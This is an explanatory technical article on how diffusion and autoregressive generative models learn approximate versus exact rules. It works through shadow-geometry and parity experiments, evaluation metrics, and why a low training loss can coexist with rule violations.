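# Approximate and exact rule learning in neural generative models

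## What is the difference between a rough rule and an exact one?

A neural generative model, such as a system that draws pictures or writes text, is a neural network that learns from examples and then produces new ones of the same kind. Its output often follows a pattern in the examples roughly but not exactly. In a generated picture of a pole in sunlight, the shadow may fall on the correct side, away from the sun, but be too long for the sun's height. Whether the model has learned how shadows work depends on what "learning a rule" means.

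A generative model approximates the probability distribution that its training examples come from, which nobody can write down. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a search for the network parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that bring the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the data, judging from a finite sample. The distribution is joint, meaning that it gives a probability to each combination of features. Suppose the sun is on the left in half of the training pictures and on the right in the other half, and the shadow always lies on the opposite side. "Sun left" and "shadow left" then each have probability one half, but the combination of the two has probability zero. A model that matched the separate frequencies and ignored the combinations would put the shadow on the wrong side in half of its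 pictures.

In this setting, a rule is a restriction on which combinations occur at all. The model has to learn it from examples alone. Han, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* that a model with a perfect estimate of the joint distribution would also have the rule, because that distribution includes how one feature depends on another. In practice the estimate has errors, and some damage a rule far more than others.

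### How the models learn and generate

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the standard recipe. To train the network, one repeats a short routine many times:

1. Draw an image from the training set.
2. Pick one of 1,000 noise stages at random.
3. Mix the image with random noise in the proportion that belongs to that stage, from a faint trace at the lowest stage to almost nothing but noise at the highest.
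4. Have the network estimate the noise in the mixture, and adjust its parameters slightly to reduce the squared error of the estimate.

Generation runs the stages in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each stage, the network estimates the remaining noise, and the sampling program subtracts a fraction of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise (none at the last stage). After 1,000 stages, the result is an image.

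Anyone who knows the mixture and the noise can work out the clean image, so the same training can take the clean image as its target. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, write the loss in this form. With σ (sigma) for the noise level, the amount of noise added, the denoising loss at one level is

L(σ) = average of ‖D(x + σz, σ) − x‖²

Here x is a training image, z is standard random noise, D is the network's guess at the clean image, and the squared double bars denote the sum of squared differences over all pixels. Training combines these losses across the noise levels. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, each weighted by its probability. Subtracting the noisy image from that average and dividing by σ² gives the score, which is the direction in which the noisy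 image should move to become more probable. This procedure is also called *denoising score matching*. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) restates an older result that justifies it, which is that the loss for removing noise equals the loss for estimating the score itself, up to a constant that the network cannot change.

An autoregressive model produces a sequence one token at a time, each given those before it. A token may be a piece of a word, a digit or a chess move. The method rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole sequence into a product:

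p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ given x₁) · … · p(xₙ given x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During training, the network receives the true beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The next-token loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true token. A true token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. To generate a sequence, the network draws a token from its predicted probabilities, appends it, and repeats with the longer sequence. It does not change a token after drawing it. A diffusion model instead reworks the whole image at every stage, and Lai and colleagues describe it as proceeding from coarse structure to fine detail.

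Neither formula has a term for rules, so a rule affects a diffusion model's training only through the average clean image, and an autoregressive model's training only through the probability of the next token.

### One shadow, two rules

The pole and its shadow give both kinds of rule in a form that one can measure. Let the sun stand at a horizontal distance l₁ from the pole and at a height h₁ above its top. The pole has height h₂ and its shadow has length l₂. The ray that grazes the top of the pole reaches the ground at the tip of the shadow, so sun, pole top and shadow tip lie on one straight line. The two right-angled triangles along this line have the same angles, and their sides are in proportion:

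l₂ · h₁ = l₁ · h₂

If l₁ = 0.3 and h₁ = h₂ = 0.2, as fractions of the picture's width, the shadow must be 0.3 long. A picture with a shadow of 0.36 on the far side of the pole looks reasonable, but the shadow is a fifth too long.

The fine rule is the exact relation that every training example satisfies. In this case, it is that the three points lie on one line. A coarse rule is a weaker condition that the fine rule implies, such as that the sun and shadow lie on opposite sides of the pole. Han and colleagues used this pair of rules in an experiment with artificial images. The equation alone is not quite the fine rule because it compares only lengths, so a shadow of 0.3 on the same side as the sun would also satisfy it. A fine rule implies many coarse rules. Another is "the shadow grows as the sun moves sideways away from the pole, at a fixed height", which is much harder to satisfy than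 the rule about sides. The claim that a model has learned "the coarse rule" therefore means little unless it specifies which coarse rule.

No generated image satisfies an equation between measured lengths exactly, so a test needs a tolerance, a stated margin within which a sample still counts as obeying the rule. Han and colleagues divide one side of the equation by the other and accept a ratio between 0.99 and 1.01. The shadow of length 0.36 has a ratio of 1.2 and fails; to pass, it would have to be between 0.297 and 0.303. In the 32-pixel-wide images they used, the correct shadow is 9.6 pixels long and the margin is about a tenth of a pixel on each side, so even a shadow of exactly ten pixels fails, with a ratio of 1.04. With a margin this narrow, the pixel grid and the measuring procedure can themselves cause failures. One can check for this by measuring the training images in the same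 way, since they obey the rule by construction.

The violation rate is the share of generated samples that break a stated rule by more than a stated tolerance, so it depends on both the tolerance and which samples are counted. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 generated pictures have no recognisable pole or shadow, and 630 of the other 700 miss the tolerance. The rate is 63 per cent of all the pictures but 90 per cent of the readable ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, avoid this ambiguity by sorting outputs into four classes: unreadable, readable but against the rule, copied from the training set, and both new and correct. Copies need a separate class because a model that reproduces its training examples breaks no rule but may not have learned any.

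A low violation rate describes only a network's outputs, and some researchers require more before they say the network has a model of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, note that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every position in noughts and crosses, yet few people would call the table a model of the game. They require that some simple function of the network's internal state recover the state of the world. The difference between the two standards matters for inputs unlike those in the test, because a lookup table has no entry for them.

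### Precision, number and distance

The shadow rule is hard because a length has to be accurate to within a small fraction of its true value. Other rules don't require precise measurement and are hard for different reasons.

Rules differ in the number of elements they join. Wang and colleagues isolate this property with images of 36 cells, each with the value +1 or −1. They divide the cells into groups of equal size and require an even number of −1s in every group, which is a parity rule. In a group of three, four of the eight possible patterns satisfy the rule. Across those four patterns, any two cells show all four combinations of values equally often, as they would without the rule, so the restriction can be detected only by looking at all three cells together. A rule's interaction order is the smallest number of elements that must be looked at together to find any statistical trace of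 the rule. For parity, it equals the size of the group.

The interaction order can be smaller than the number of elements needed to check the rule. Lu and colleagues trained models on images with a handwritten digit in each corner, where the two upper digits have the same sum as the two lower ones. Checking this rule requires all four digits. They treat any two digits as independent, which is only roughly true. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 satisfy the rule. If these are equally common, the top row is two zeros in one case out of 670. If the digits were independent but had the same individual frequencies, this would happen in four or five cases out of 670. So a pair of digits gives a little information about the sum rule, whereas a pair of cells gives none about a parity rule over three or more cells.

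Distance is the remaining source of difficulty. Suppose the last line of a long document must repeat the serial number in its first line. Each digit has to match only one earlier digit, and nothing needs measuring, but hundreds of lines lie in between. In images, Lu and colleagues report a *local generation bias*, in which the network cleans up each region mainly by reference to that region. In a U-Net, a common type of image network, more than three quarters of the sensitivity for the top-left digit stayed within that digit's quarter of the picture throughout training. Networks that can in principle use the whole image also showed the bias, at least early in training, so an inability to use distant regions does not explain it. However, the corner digits are both far apart and linked in groups of four, so this experiment does not show how much of the difficulty comes from distance alone.

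The common remark that a model "gets the gist" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model has learned the right relation but applies it imprecisely, as with the shadow that is a fifth too long, or that its output is precise but mostly lacks the relation, as in the digit experiment. There, the U-Net learned to draw legible digits, but only 20.6 per cent of its images had matching sums, compared with 6.7 per cent for digits picked at random. Wang and colleagues saw the same split during training. In a run with groups of three cells, the model first learned to produce clean values close to +1 or −1 while the parity of its groups was still at chance, and it learned the parity rule later, in a sharp rise. Someone who inspected only the sharpness of the pictures would have declared success too early. A parity rule also allows no near misses, since changing any single cell makes a correct group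 incorrect.

### Valid outputs, all of them, in the right proportions

A model that never breaks the rule achieves validity, but it may still leave out most of what the rule allows. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the extreme example of a language model that outputs only "I am a language model", which is never false but is useless. They call a generating method consistent if, as the training sample grows, the probability that the resulting model can output only valid strings from outside the training set approaches one. The method has breadth if the probability that the model can output every such string approaches one. Their main theorem is that, for most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models, including next-token predictors, cannot have both. The theorem concerns unknown languages with infinitely many strings,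 so it does not rule out a model mastering a finite rule such as parity on 36 cells. But it shows that validity and coverage are separate goals, and that pursuing one can reduce the other.

Under a parity rule with groups of three, 36 cells form twelve groups, each with four permitted patterns, which makes 4¹², or about 16.8 million, valid images. Wang and colleagues trained on 4,096 of them in the run described above. A model that only reproduced its training images would score perfectly on validity but cover just one in every 4,096 valid images.

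Many sequence models cannot achieve validity in the strictest sense. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, observe that a language model that gives every string a positive probability, as most do, must produce false ones with positive probability. That probability may be negligible, so a measured violation rate is more informative than a yes or no answer about whether violations are possible. A stricter test for sequence models is soundness, which requires that a model never produce an invalid continuation of any valid sequence. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that none of its chess models were sound.

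A model that follows the rule in every picture can still get the frequencies wrong. Suppose it draws every possible arrangement of sun, pole and shadow, always with the correct shadow length, but puts the sun on the left in 99% of its pictures, compared with half of those in the training set. The imbalance may not matter to an illustrator, but someone who uses the pictures to estimate how often a shadow crosses the path on the left would get a badly wrong answer.

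The usual quality scores do not clearly distinguish these achievements. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) objected in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* that single-number measures cannot tell poor samples from poor coverage. One such measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and spread of image features in real and generated pictures. Han and colleagues give a small example in which the FID is exactly zero even though the model gets the relation between two features wrong. The true data form two round clusters, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and within each cluster the features are unrelated. The model produces a single elongated cloud with the same average and spread, in which the features rise and fall together throughout.

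Precision and recall measure two of the three achievements separately. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines precision as the fraction of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall as the fraction of that range which the model covers. Both measures check only whether images fall within a range, not how often they occur. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) addresses frequency with a ratio that can be computed at each point. The ratio is near 0 where the model generates something absent from the data, near 2 where the model omits something present in the data, and in between where the model produces too much or too little of something real. None of these measures replaces a direct test of a fine rule, because they estimate the range of real images from a finite sample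 at limited resolution, so a picture with a shadow of 0.36 may well lie close enough to real pictures to count as one of them.

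## What do image generators learn when the rule is known?

A direct test of whether a model has learned a fine rule needs pictures whose exact rule is known. Photographs rarely meet this requirement, so Han and colleagues wrote programs that draw four kinds of simple picture, each with a built-in rule, and trained a small diffusion model on each kind. They based the rules on mistakes they had seen in large image generators like Stable Diffusion 3.5, such as shadows that pointed the wrong way and mirror images that did not match the object. The numbers below come from their February 2025 preprint. They published the work that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference, with the same abstract. In a lay summary for the conference, they also mention experiments on real-world datasets.

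### Four pictures with a built-in rule

In Task A, a pole casts a shadow. The coarse rule is that the sun and the shadow are on opposite sides of the pole, and the fine rule is that the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow line up exactly. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the program draws a pole between 6.4 and 12.8 pixels high, chooses a horizontal position for the sun and always places the sun at twice the height of the pole. This makes the task simpler than predicting real shadows, because the shadow in every training picture is exactly as long as the sun's horizontal distance from the pole. A model could therefore get every shadow right without relating its length to the sun's height.

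Task B imitates perspective with two upright rectangles and a viewer at the left edge. Under the coarse rule, the nearer rectangle is taller. Han and colleagues print two different equations for the fine rule. The equation in their main text makes height proportional to distance, which contradicts the coarse rule because the farther rectangle would be taller. The equation in their overview figure is consistent with the coarse rule because it makes height times distance the same for both rectangles. For example, if one rectangle is 15 pixels high at a distance of 8 pixels, the other must be 6 pixels high at a distance of 20.

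Task C has two touching circles. The coarse rule is only that their radii differ, and the fine rule is that one radius is √2 (about 1.414) times the other. Task D has one square in the upper half and another in the lower half. The coarse rule is that the upper square is smaller, and the fine rule is that the lower square's sides are exactly 1.5 times as long as the upper square's.

Han and colleagues trained one model per task, using the standard recipe and a U-Net with 14 million parameters. The training sets held 4,000 pictures for task A and 2,000 for each of the other tasks, and the models trained on them for 400 to 1,600 passes. The models worked directly on pixels, whereas Stable Diffusion and similar systems first compress each image and lose some detail. Han and colleagues therefore expected their set-up to make exact relations easier to learn, if anything. Each model then generated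 2,000 pictures.

### From pixels to lengths

A measuring program enlarged every generated picture to 128 by 128 pixels and processed it in three steps:

1. It picked out the objects by their colours, since the drawing program had used a separate colour range for each.
2. It counted the objects and marked the picture as invalid if one was missing.
3. It located key points, such as the centre of the sun and the tip of the shadow, and computed the lengths between them.

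For the coarse rules, it then only had to compare positions or sizes. For the fine rules, Han and colleagues plotted the two quantities that the rule ties together, fitted a straight line through the points and computed R², the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for. R² is 1 if all the points lie on the line. They left out the most extreme 5 per cent of the values. The training pictures, measured in the same way, gave an R² near 1 and a line close to the correct one. The generated pictures did not:

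| Task | Invalid pictures | Coarse violations | R² for the fine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sun and shadow | 30.15% | 1 | 0.85 |
| B: two rectangles | 40.45% | 0 | 0.83 |
| C: two circles | 41.75% | 0 | 0.57 |
| D: two squares | 24.90% | 0 | 0.79 |

Only one of roughly 5,250 usable pictures broke a coarse rule. In task A, the ratio between the two sides of the shadow equation came within 1 per cent of the correct value in 10 usable pictures (0.7 per cent). Han and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn coarse rules but struggle with fine ones, and they support this with a theorem about a simplified network.

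Many pictures are left out as invalid, some perhaps for a harmless reason. In task B, if the drawing program follows the equation in the figure, a rectangle 12 pixels high at a distance of one pixel needs a partner at 16 pixels that is three quarters of a pixel high. A training picture like that might have no visible second rectangle. Han and colleagues do not report how many training pictures their program marks as invalid, so the 40 per cent in task B may partly reflect the training pictures.

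They also checked whether the ten accurate shadow pictures were copies. They described each picture by 13 numbers, four for the lengths and nine for the colours, and looked for the nearest training picture. None was a close match. However, the colours weigh heavily in this comparison and are unrelated to the rule. The geometry of a task A picture depends on only two free choices, the sun's position and the pole's height. The 4,000 training pictures are spread over the ranges that the program uses, so there are about 26 for every combination of one pixel of sun position and one pixel of pole height. Any correct picture therefore has nearly the same geometry as some training picture, and task A can hardly distinguish a model that applies the rule from one that recalls a layout and changes its colours.

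### What the coarse successes are worth

Every training picture in task A has the sun and the shadow on opposite sides, so the model never saw a picture that breaks the coarse rule. Han and colleagues expected few violations for this reason, because earlier work had found that diffusion models rarely produce kinds of pictures that are absent from their training data. A low count of violations may therefore show only that the model stays close to its training data.

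The model still did well on task A, putting the shadow on the wrong side in only one of the 1,397 usable pictures. A model that ignored the sun when placing the shadow would have done so in about half of them, or some 700, so this model must have connected two separate parts of the picture.

The coarse rules in tasks C and D are much easier to satisfy. Two circles drawn at random sizes almost always have different radii, so nearly any model that can draw two circles would have zero coarse violations in task C. In task D, the lower square should be 1.5 times as wide as the upper one, and an image breaks the coarse rule only if the ratio is 1 or less, an error of at least a third. The two rules here are different tolerances on the same ratio. The absence of coarse violations therefore limits how large the errors can be, and it can be explained without supposing that the model learned "smaller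 above, larger below" separately.

A better test would ask for pictures that the training set leaves out but the rule still covers. Task A allows such a test because its drawing program places the sun either near the pole or far from it. If the pole stands in the middle of the picture, as the listed ranges suggest, the sun is always 0 to 6 or 10 to 16 pixels away, so the training set has no examples between 6 and 10. A model that had learned the relation would draw an 8-pixel shadow for a sun 8 pixels away. Han and colleagues do not report whether their model ever put the sun in that gap, or what the shadow looked like.

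### Could the training pictures pass the 1 per cent test?

For a shadow ten pixels long, the 1 per cent margin is a tenth of a pixel. Enlarging the picture before measuring reduces the measuring step to a quarter of an original pixel, still two and a half times the margin. Enlarging also cannot add detail missing from the original, except where soft edges give some indication of a position between two pixels.

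Han and colleagues do not report what share of the training pictures pass the same test, which is the obvious control. They write that enlarging lets the training pictures show the rule precisely, and they offer the R² near 1 as evidence that the measurement works. But R² can be near 1 even if every picture fails a 1 per cent test. In task C, for example, the first circle has a diameter between 3.2 and 9.6 pixels, and the second should be √2 times as wide. If the drawing program rounds both diameters to whole pixels, the possible pairs include 5 and 7 (a ratio of 1.400), 7 and 10 (1.429) and 8 and 11 (1.375), and none of the possible pairs is within 1 per cent of √2. R² would still be about 0.96, because the rounding errors are small compared with the range of sizes.

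Rounding could distort the ratio much less in task A, where the sun's distance and the shadow's length are equal. If the program rounds both in the same way, the errors cancel and the ratio stays at exactly 1. The share of training pictures that pass could be anywhere from none to nearly all, depending on the task and on how the program draws edges. Without knowing that share, we can't tell from the ten accurate pictures how far the model falls short of its training pictures.

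The measurements support the broader finding better than they support this count. Han and colleagues measured training and generated pictures with the same program, and the R² values differ by far more than rounding would explain, at least in task C. They also trained a model on 64 by 64 pixel pictures for task A, which halves the relative size of a pixel, and saw almost no improvement. This suggests that the pixel grid did not cause most of the error. However, they validated the colour-based measurement on clean training pictures, and it may be wrong more often on generated pictures, which may have smudged edges or slightly wrong colours.

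In *When rule learning breaks*, Wang, Finn and Liu tested diffusion models on parity rules, which don't require measuring lengths. The models failed on large groups of cells. Deeper networks could handle larger groups, but they still failed beyond some size. Diffusion models therefore miss some exact rules even where measurement cannot explain the failure, although parity rules are hard for a different reason than shadow lengths are.

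### What an R² of 0.85 leaves open

If the model had learned only that shadows fall on the side away from the sun, the lengths would be unrelated and R² would be close to zero. The R² of 0.85 shows that the task A model clearly learned much more than the official coarse rule. *When rule learning breaks* describes the result as learning a coarse proportional relationship. That description fits the data better than the contrast between opposite sides and exact alignment.

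Even that description may overstate what a model has learned. Because the sun is always either near or far, a model could follow a cruder rule, drawing a short shadow for a near sun and a long one for a far sun, and pick the exact length at random within each range. Suppose the drawing program uses the two ranges equally often and spreads the sun evenly within each. Near suns then have an average distance of 3 pixels and far suns an average of 13, and this difference accounts for 25 of the 28 square pixels of variance in the shadow's length. If such a model drew the heights of the sun and pole correctly, its R² would be about 0.81.

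That is close to the measured 0.85, but it does not prove that the trained model follows the cruder rule. The plotted quantities are products of a length and a height, so errors in the heights also lower R², and a model that predicts shadow length well could have the same R². Calculating R² separately for near and far suns would distinguish between these two explanations.

Given this, it is odd that only 10 of the trained model's 1,397 pictures passed the 1 per cent test. The imaginary model that picks lengths at random within each range would pass in about 37, or 2.7 per cent. Errors in the heights, the coarse steps in which the program measures, or a small systematic offset could each explain part of the shortfall. Such an offset would arise if, for example, the colour mask trimmed the end of every shadow.

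Han and colleagues also looked for an easy way out of the problem by varying the conditions of task A one at a time:

- **Longer training.** R² rose from 0.19 after 200 passes through the data to 0.85 after 400, then stayed around 0.85 up to 4,000 passes.
- **More examples.** Training sets of 20,000 and 40,000 pictures left R² and the fitted line almost unchanged.
- **Other networks.** They replaced the U-Net with four transformers, networks that can relate distant parts of a picture directly. These were the small and base versions of two designs, DiT and SiT, with 33 and 130 million parameters. None brought a significant improvement, and the small DiT did slightly worse.

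The result for larger training sets is unsurprising, because there were already about 26 examples for each pixel-sized combination of sun position and pole height. The comparison of networks is weaker evidence, because Han and colleagues trained every network with the U-Net's settings, and a transformer nearly ten times as large may need different ones. They ran these variations only on task A, so the plateau may not occur with the other rules.

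They also suggest that rules about size, as in tasks C and D, are harder than rules about position, because positions give the model more explicit cues. The R² values only partly support this. The squares in task D reached 0.79, not far below 0.83 for the rectangles, and most of the contrast comes from the circles. The circles are also among the smallest objects in the experiment, and a curved outline a few pixels across is hard to draw or measure accurately.

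### A perfect quality score with the wrong relation

The large generators whose mistakes prompted these experiments do well on the usual quality scores. To explain how this is possible, Han and colleagues compare two round clusters with one elongated cloud. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the pair of clusters and the cloud is exactly zero.

The true data have two features, x and y, and are split equally between two clusters centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each cluster, both features have variance 1. Over the whole dataset, the distance between the centres raises each variance to 2 and creates a covariance of 1, because x and y tend to be positive together or negative together. The model's cloud is bell-shaped and has the same average, variances and covariance.

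With μ for the averages and Σ for the covariance matrices (the tables of variances and covariances), the formula for the FID is:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Here the two averages are equal and the two matrices are equal, so each term is zero. The formula depends on the data only through these averages and matrices.

The relation between the features is nevertheless different. In the true data, the average y for a given x is tanh(x), which levels off at 1 because a large x only indicates that the point belongs to the upper cluster. In the model's cloud, the average y is x/2, which keeps growing. At x = 3, the true average is about 1.0 and the model's is 1.5, so using the model to predict y would give a value about 50% too high, even though its FID is perfect.

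The example shows that a perfect score is possible even when a relation is wrong, but not how often this happens. In practice, the FID uses many features from an image-recognition network, and some of these could respond to a misplaced shadow. Han and colleagues do not report the FID for their own four models, so their results don't show whether the score reacts to the errors they measured.

### Steering and filtering with a classifier

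The models occasionally produced an accurate picture, so Han and colleagues tried to make this happen more often by using a classifier, a second network that judges whether a picture obeys the fine rule. For each task, they built a dataset of three classes with 2,000 pictures each. One class satisfied the fine rule, and the other two satisfied only the coarse rule.

They used classifiers in two ways. In classifier guidance, the sampling program slightly adjusts the half-finished picture during generation to raise the classifier's confidence in the correct class. In filtering, the diffusion model generates pictures without guidance, and a classifier trained on clean pictures discards finished ones that it classifies as wrong.

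To compare the results, Han and colleagues added a second measure, Error, which is zero for a perfect result. It adds up how far the fitted line's slope is from the correct slope, how far the line misses the origin, and the standard deviation of the difference between the fitted and correct lines. As defined, all three terms compare the two lines, so Error measures systematic tilt or shift, while R² measures scatter around the fitted line.

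| Task | No help | Guidance | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sun and shadow | Error 0.25, R² 0.85 | Error 0.21, R² 0.90 | Error 0.17, R² 0.90 |
| B: two rectangles | Error 0.11, R² 0.83 | Error 0.10, R² 0.85 | Error 0.05, R² 0.86 |
| C: two circles | Error 0.41, R² 0.57 | Error 0.26, R² 0.67 | Error 0.25, R² 0.64 |
| D: two squares | Error 0.46, R² 0.79 | Error 0.43, R² 0.84 | Error 0.39, R² 0.85 |

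Both methods improved every number, mostly by a little. The guidance results are somewhat inflated because Han and colleagues tried two schedules for the guidance strength and reported the better one for each task. They regard filtering as an upper bound on what guidance can achieve, since the filtering classifier sees pictures without noise, but guidance had the higher R² in task C.

The classifiers were the weak point. The guidance classifiers, which had to classify noisy pictures, were right 51 to 63 per cent of the time even on their own training data, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three equal classes. The filtering classifiers were right on 60 to 80 per cent of new pictures. Such a filter cannot do much when so few pictures obey the rule. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures obey it and the filter classifies 70 per cent of each kind correctly. It keeps 7 of the correct pictures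 and 297 of the incorrect ones, so about 2 per cent of the remaining pictures are correct. The gains in the table probably come from discarding pictures that break the rule by a wide margin.

Han and colleagues take the low accuracy as a sign that fine rules leave only a faint signal in the pictures. If so, the rules would be hard for the diffusion models to learn too, since the classifiers struggled even with labels telling them which pictures were correct, and the diffusion models had no such labels. The pixel grid may again be part of the reason. If a correct picture and a near miss differ by less than a pixel, they can look identical at this size, and then no classifier could separate them.

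Both methods also require someone who can state the fine rule and produce near misses for training. That was easy with circles and squares, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible with real images, where such rules are hard to define or detect.

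## How can the training loss be small while a rule is broken?

Han and colleagues' shadow model put nearly every shadow on the correct side of the pole but gave hardly any the correct length. In principle, training should discourage this, because the denoising loss and the next-token loss are both lowest when the model's distribution equals the true one, which never breaks the rule. But a model can break the rule in half of its outputs and still have a loss very close to that minimum, and for simple rules we can calculate how close.

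### One bit in every group

In a sequence of random bits divided into groups of G, where every group has even parity, the first G − 1 bits of each group are free. No model can predict them better than chance, so each adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the loss. The last bit follows from the others. A model that has learned the rule gives it probability 1, which adds nothing to the loss, while a model that ignores the rule gives it probability one half, which adds another ln 2. The average loss per bit is therefore (G − 1)/G · ln 2 with the rule and ln 2 without it.

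| Group size | Loss per bit with the rule | Loss per bit without it | Invalid groups without it | Valid 36-bit sequences without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.462 | 0.693 | half | 1 in 4,096 |
| 6 | 0.578 | 0.693 | half | 1 in 64 |
| 36 | 0.674 | 0.693 | half | 1 in 2 |

With groups of 36 bits, a model that breaks the rule in half of all groups has an average loss less than 3 per cent higher than a model that always obeys it. The difference is even smaller for a model that gives the correct last bit a probability of 0.9. It breaks the rule in a tenth of its groups, but its average loss is only 0.003 above the minimum.

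The difference looks small because the extra loss falls on one bit and is averaged over 36. The total loss per sequence is more informative. Let E be the amount by which a model's expected total loss exceeds the lowest possible value. E is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a share v of the model's outputs is valid, E is at least −ln v, so the violation rate is at most 1 − e^(−E). For one group of 36, the ignorant model's E is ln 2 and the limit is one half, which equals its actual violation rate.

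A low enough loss does guarantee a low violation rate, but to guarantee that fewer than 1 per cent of 1,000-token sequences break the rule, the average loss per token has to be within about 0.00001 of its minimum. Nobody could confirm this for real text, because the minimum depends on how unpredictable the text itself is, which nobody knows.

A model can also write mostly nonsense while its loss stays close to the minimum. Suppose it writes nonsense 99 times out of 100 and follows the true distribution the rest of the time. Every valid sequence still has at least a hundredth of its true probability, so the total loss is at most ln 100, or 4.6, above the minimum. Over 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.005 per token. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have known since 2015 that a model with a good likelihood score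 can produce poor samples, and vice versa.

Veličković and colleagues prove a related result about copying, where a language model has to repeat a string of bits it receives. The proof uses an earlier theorem that changing one bit of a long enough input hardly changes the probabilities a transformer computes. Suppose the model copies a long string of zeros with full confidence, and someone changes the last zero to a one. The model still outputs only zeros, so its copy is wrong in just one place. If it gives the correct last bit a probability of one in a million, that bit's loss is 13.8, which adds 0.0014 to the average over 10,000 bits. As the strings get longer, the average loss approaches zero even though each of these copies is wrong.

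The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, shrinks in the same way, so training on the altered string barely corrects the mistake. In the printed proof, every prediction converges to its target. This is false at the changed bit, but the result still holds because that bit has only a tiny share of the weight. The theorem assumes that the model copies the original string with certainty at every length and always outputs the more likely bit. In experiments with a small transformer and with Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, the losses on the two strings converged as the strings grew, while the chance of copying the altered string correctly collapsed. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early.

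A model can also have a high loss when most of its answers are right. If it is right nine times out of ten and 99.9 per cent confident in every answer, its average loss is 0.692, almost the same as a coin toss, because each confident mistake adds so much to the loss. Veličković and colleagues looked for such mismatches in a transformer that they trained to report the parity of strings of up to 16 bits, saving a copy of the model every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, loss was a fair guide to accuracy, and copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

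### How noise hides a small deviation

In a diffusion model, the effect of a fine rule on the loss depends on the noise level. Let a be the correct value of some quantity in a picture, and let the model's value be a + δ. After the addition of noise with standard deviation σ, the two values turn into two bell curves of equal width whose centres are δ apart. The KL divergence is the average, under the correct curve p, of the logarithm of the ratio between p and the model's curve q:

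ln(p/q) = [(x − a − δ)² − (x − a)²] / (2σ²) = [δ² − 2δ(x − a)] / (2σ²)

Under the correct curve, x − a averages to zero, which leaves

KL = δ² / (2σ²)

For a deviation of 0.02, the divergence is 0.0008 at σ = 0.5 and 0.5 at σ = 0.02. It adds up over independent samples, so 625 samples at the higher noise level provide as much evidence as one at the lower level.

The training loss follows the same formula. In the standard setup, the network estimates the noise, so if its estimate of the clean value is off by δ, its estimate of the noise is off by δ/σ. The loss then rises by δ²/σ², which is twice the KL divergence.

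Shadows that are sometimes too long and sometimes too short raise the training loss even less than a constant shift does. Suppose a network has learned that the quantity varies around its correct value with a standard deviation s, when it is actually fixed. Given a noisy value, the network attributes a share s²/(s² + σ²) of the deviation to real variation, although all of it is noise. Its loss is too high by the square of that share.

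| Noise level σ | KL for a shift of 0.02 | Extra loss for a scatter of 0.02 | Training stages at or below σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.0000026 | 145 of 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0015 | 27 of 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 of 1,000 |

The last column follows from the noise schedule that Han and colleagues used, with σ measured relative to the image. Only 0.3 per cent of training steps therefore fall at noise levels where a deviation of 0.02 is easy to detect. The deviations in their shadow task may be somewhat larger. If a shadow is one pixel thick, has soft edges and differs from the background by 1 in brightness, an error of a tenth of a pixel in its length changes one pixel by 0.1. Even so, only 27 stages have noise at or below 0.1.

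The extra loss for a scatter also never exceeds 1, however low the noise, because the noise the network misses lies in a single direction, that of the shadow's length. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. With one unit of noise in each, a network that always estimated the noise as zero would have a loss of 3,072. Ignoring the shadow rule therefore adds at most 1/3,072 of that, and only at the stages with the least noise. This limit is the counterpart of the single ln 2 in a parity group.

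The critical range is low noise for some rules, but a parity rule affects the loss only at intermediate noise. In the parity images of Wang and colleagues, where cells have the values +1 and −1, both rule learning and the later memorisation of training examples show up around σ = 1. Flipping a cell changes its value by 2, which is still visible at that noise level. At σ = 0.2, fewer than one cell in a million is hard to read, so the network can clean up the image cell by cell without using the rule. At very high noise, the rule doesn't help because the other cells in the group are too noisy to read.

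### A theorem about two patches

These calculations suggest that the loss contains the right information about a fine rule but very little of it. Han and colleagues make the stronger claim that the denoising objective "is not compatible with rule conformity", based on a theorem about a simplified kind of image.

The image consists of several patches, each a list of d numbers. Only the first two matter here:

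x₁ = ζu and x₂ = (1 − ζ)v

The vectors u and v are fixed unit vectors at right angles to each other. They represent two features, such as a sun and a shadow, and the random number ζ (zeta) sets the strength of each. The fine rule is that the lengths (norms) of the two patches sum to one, which is always true if ζ lies between 0 and 1.
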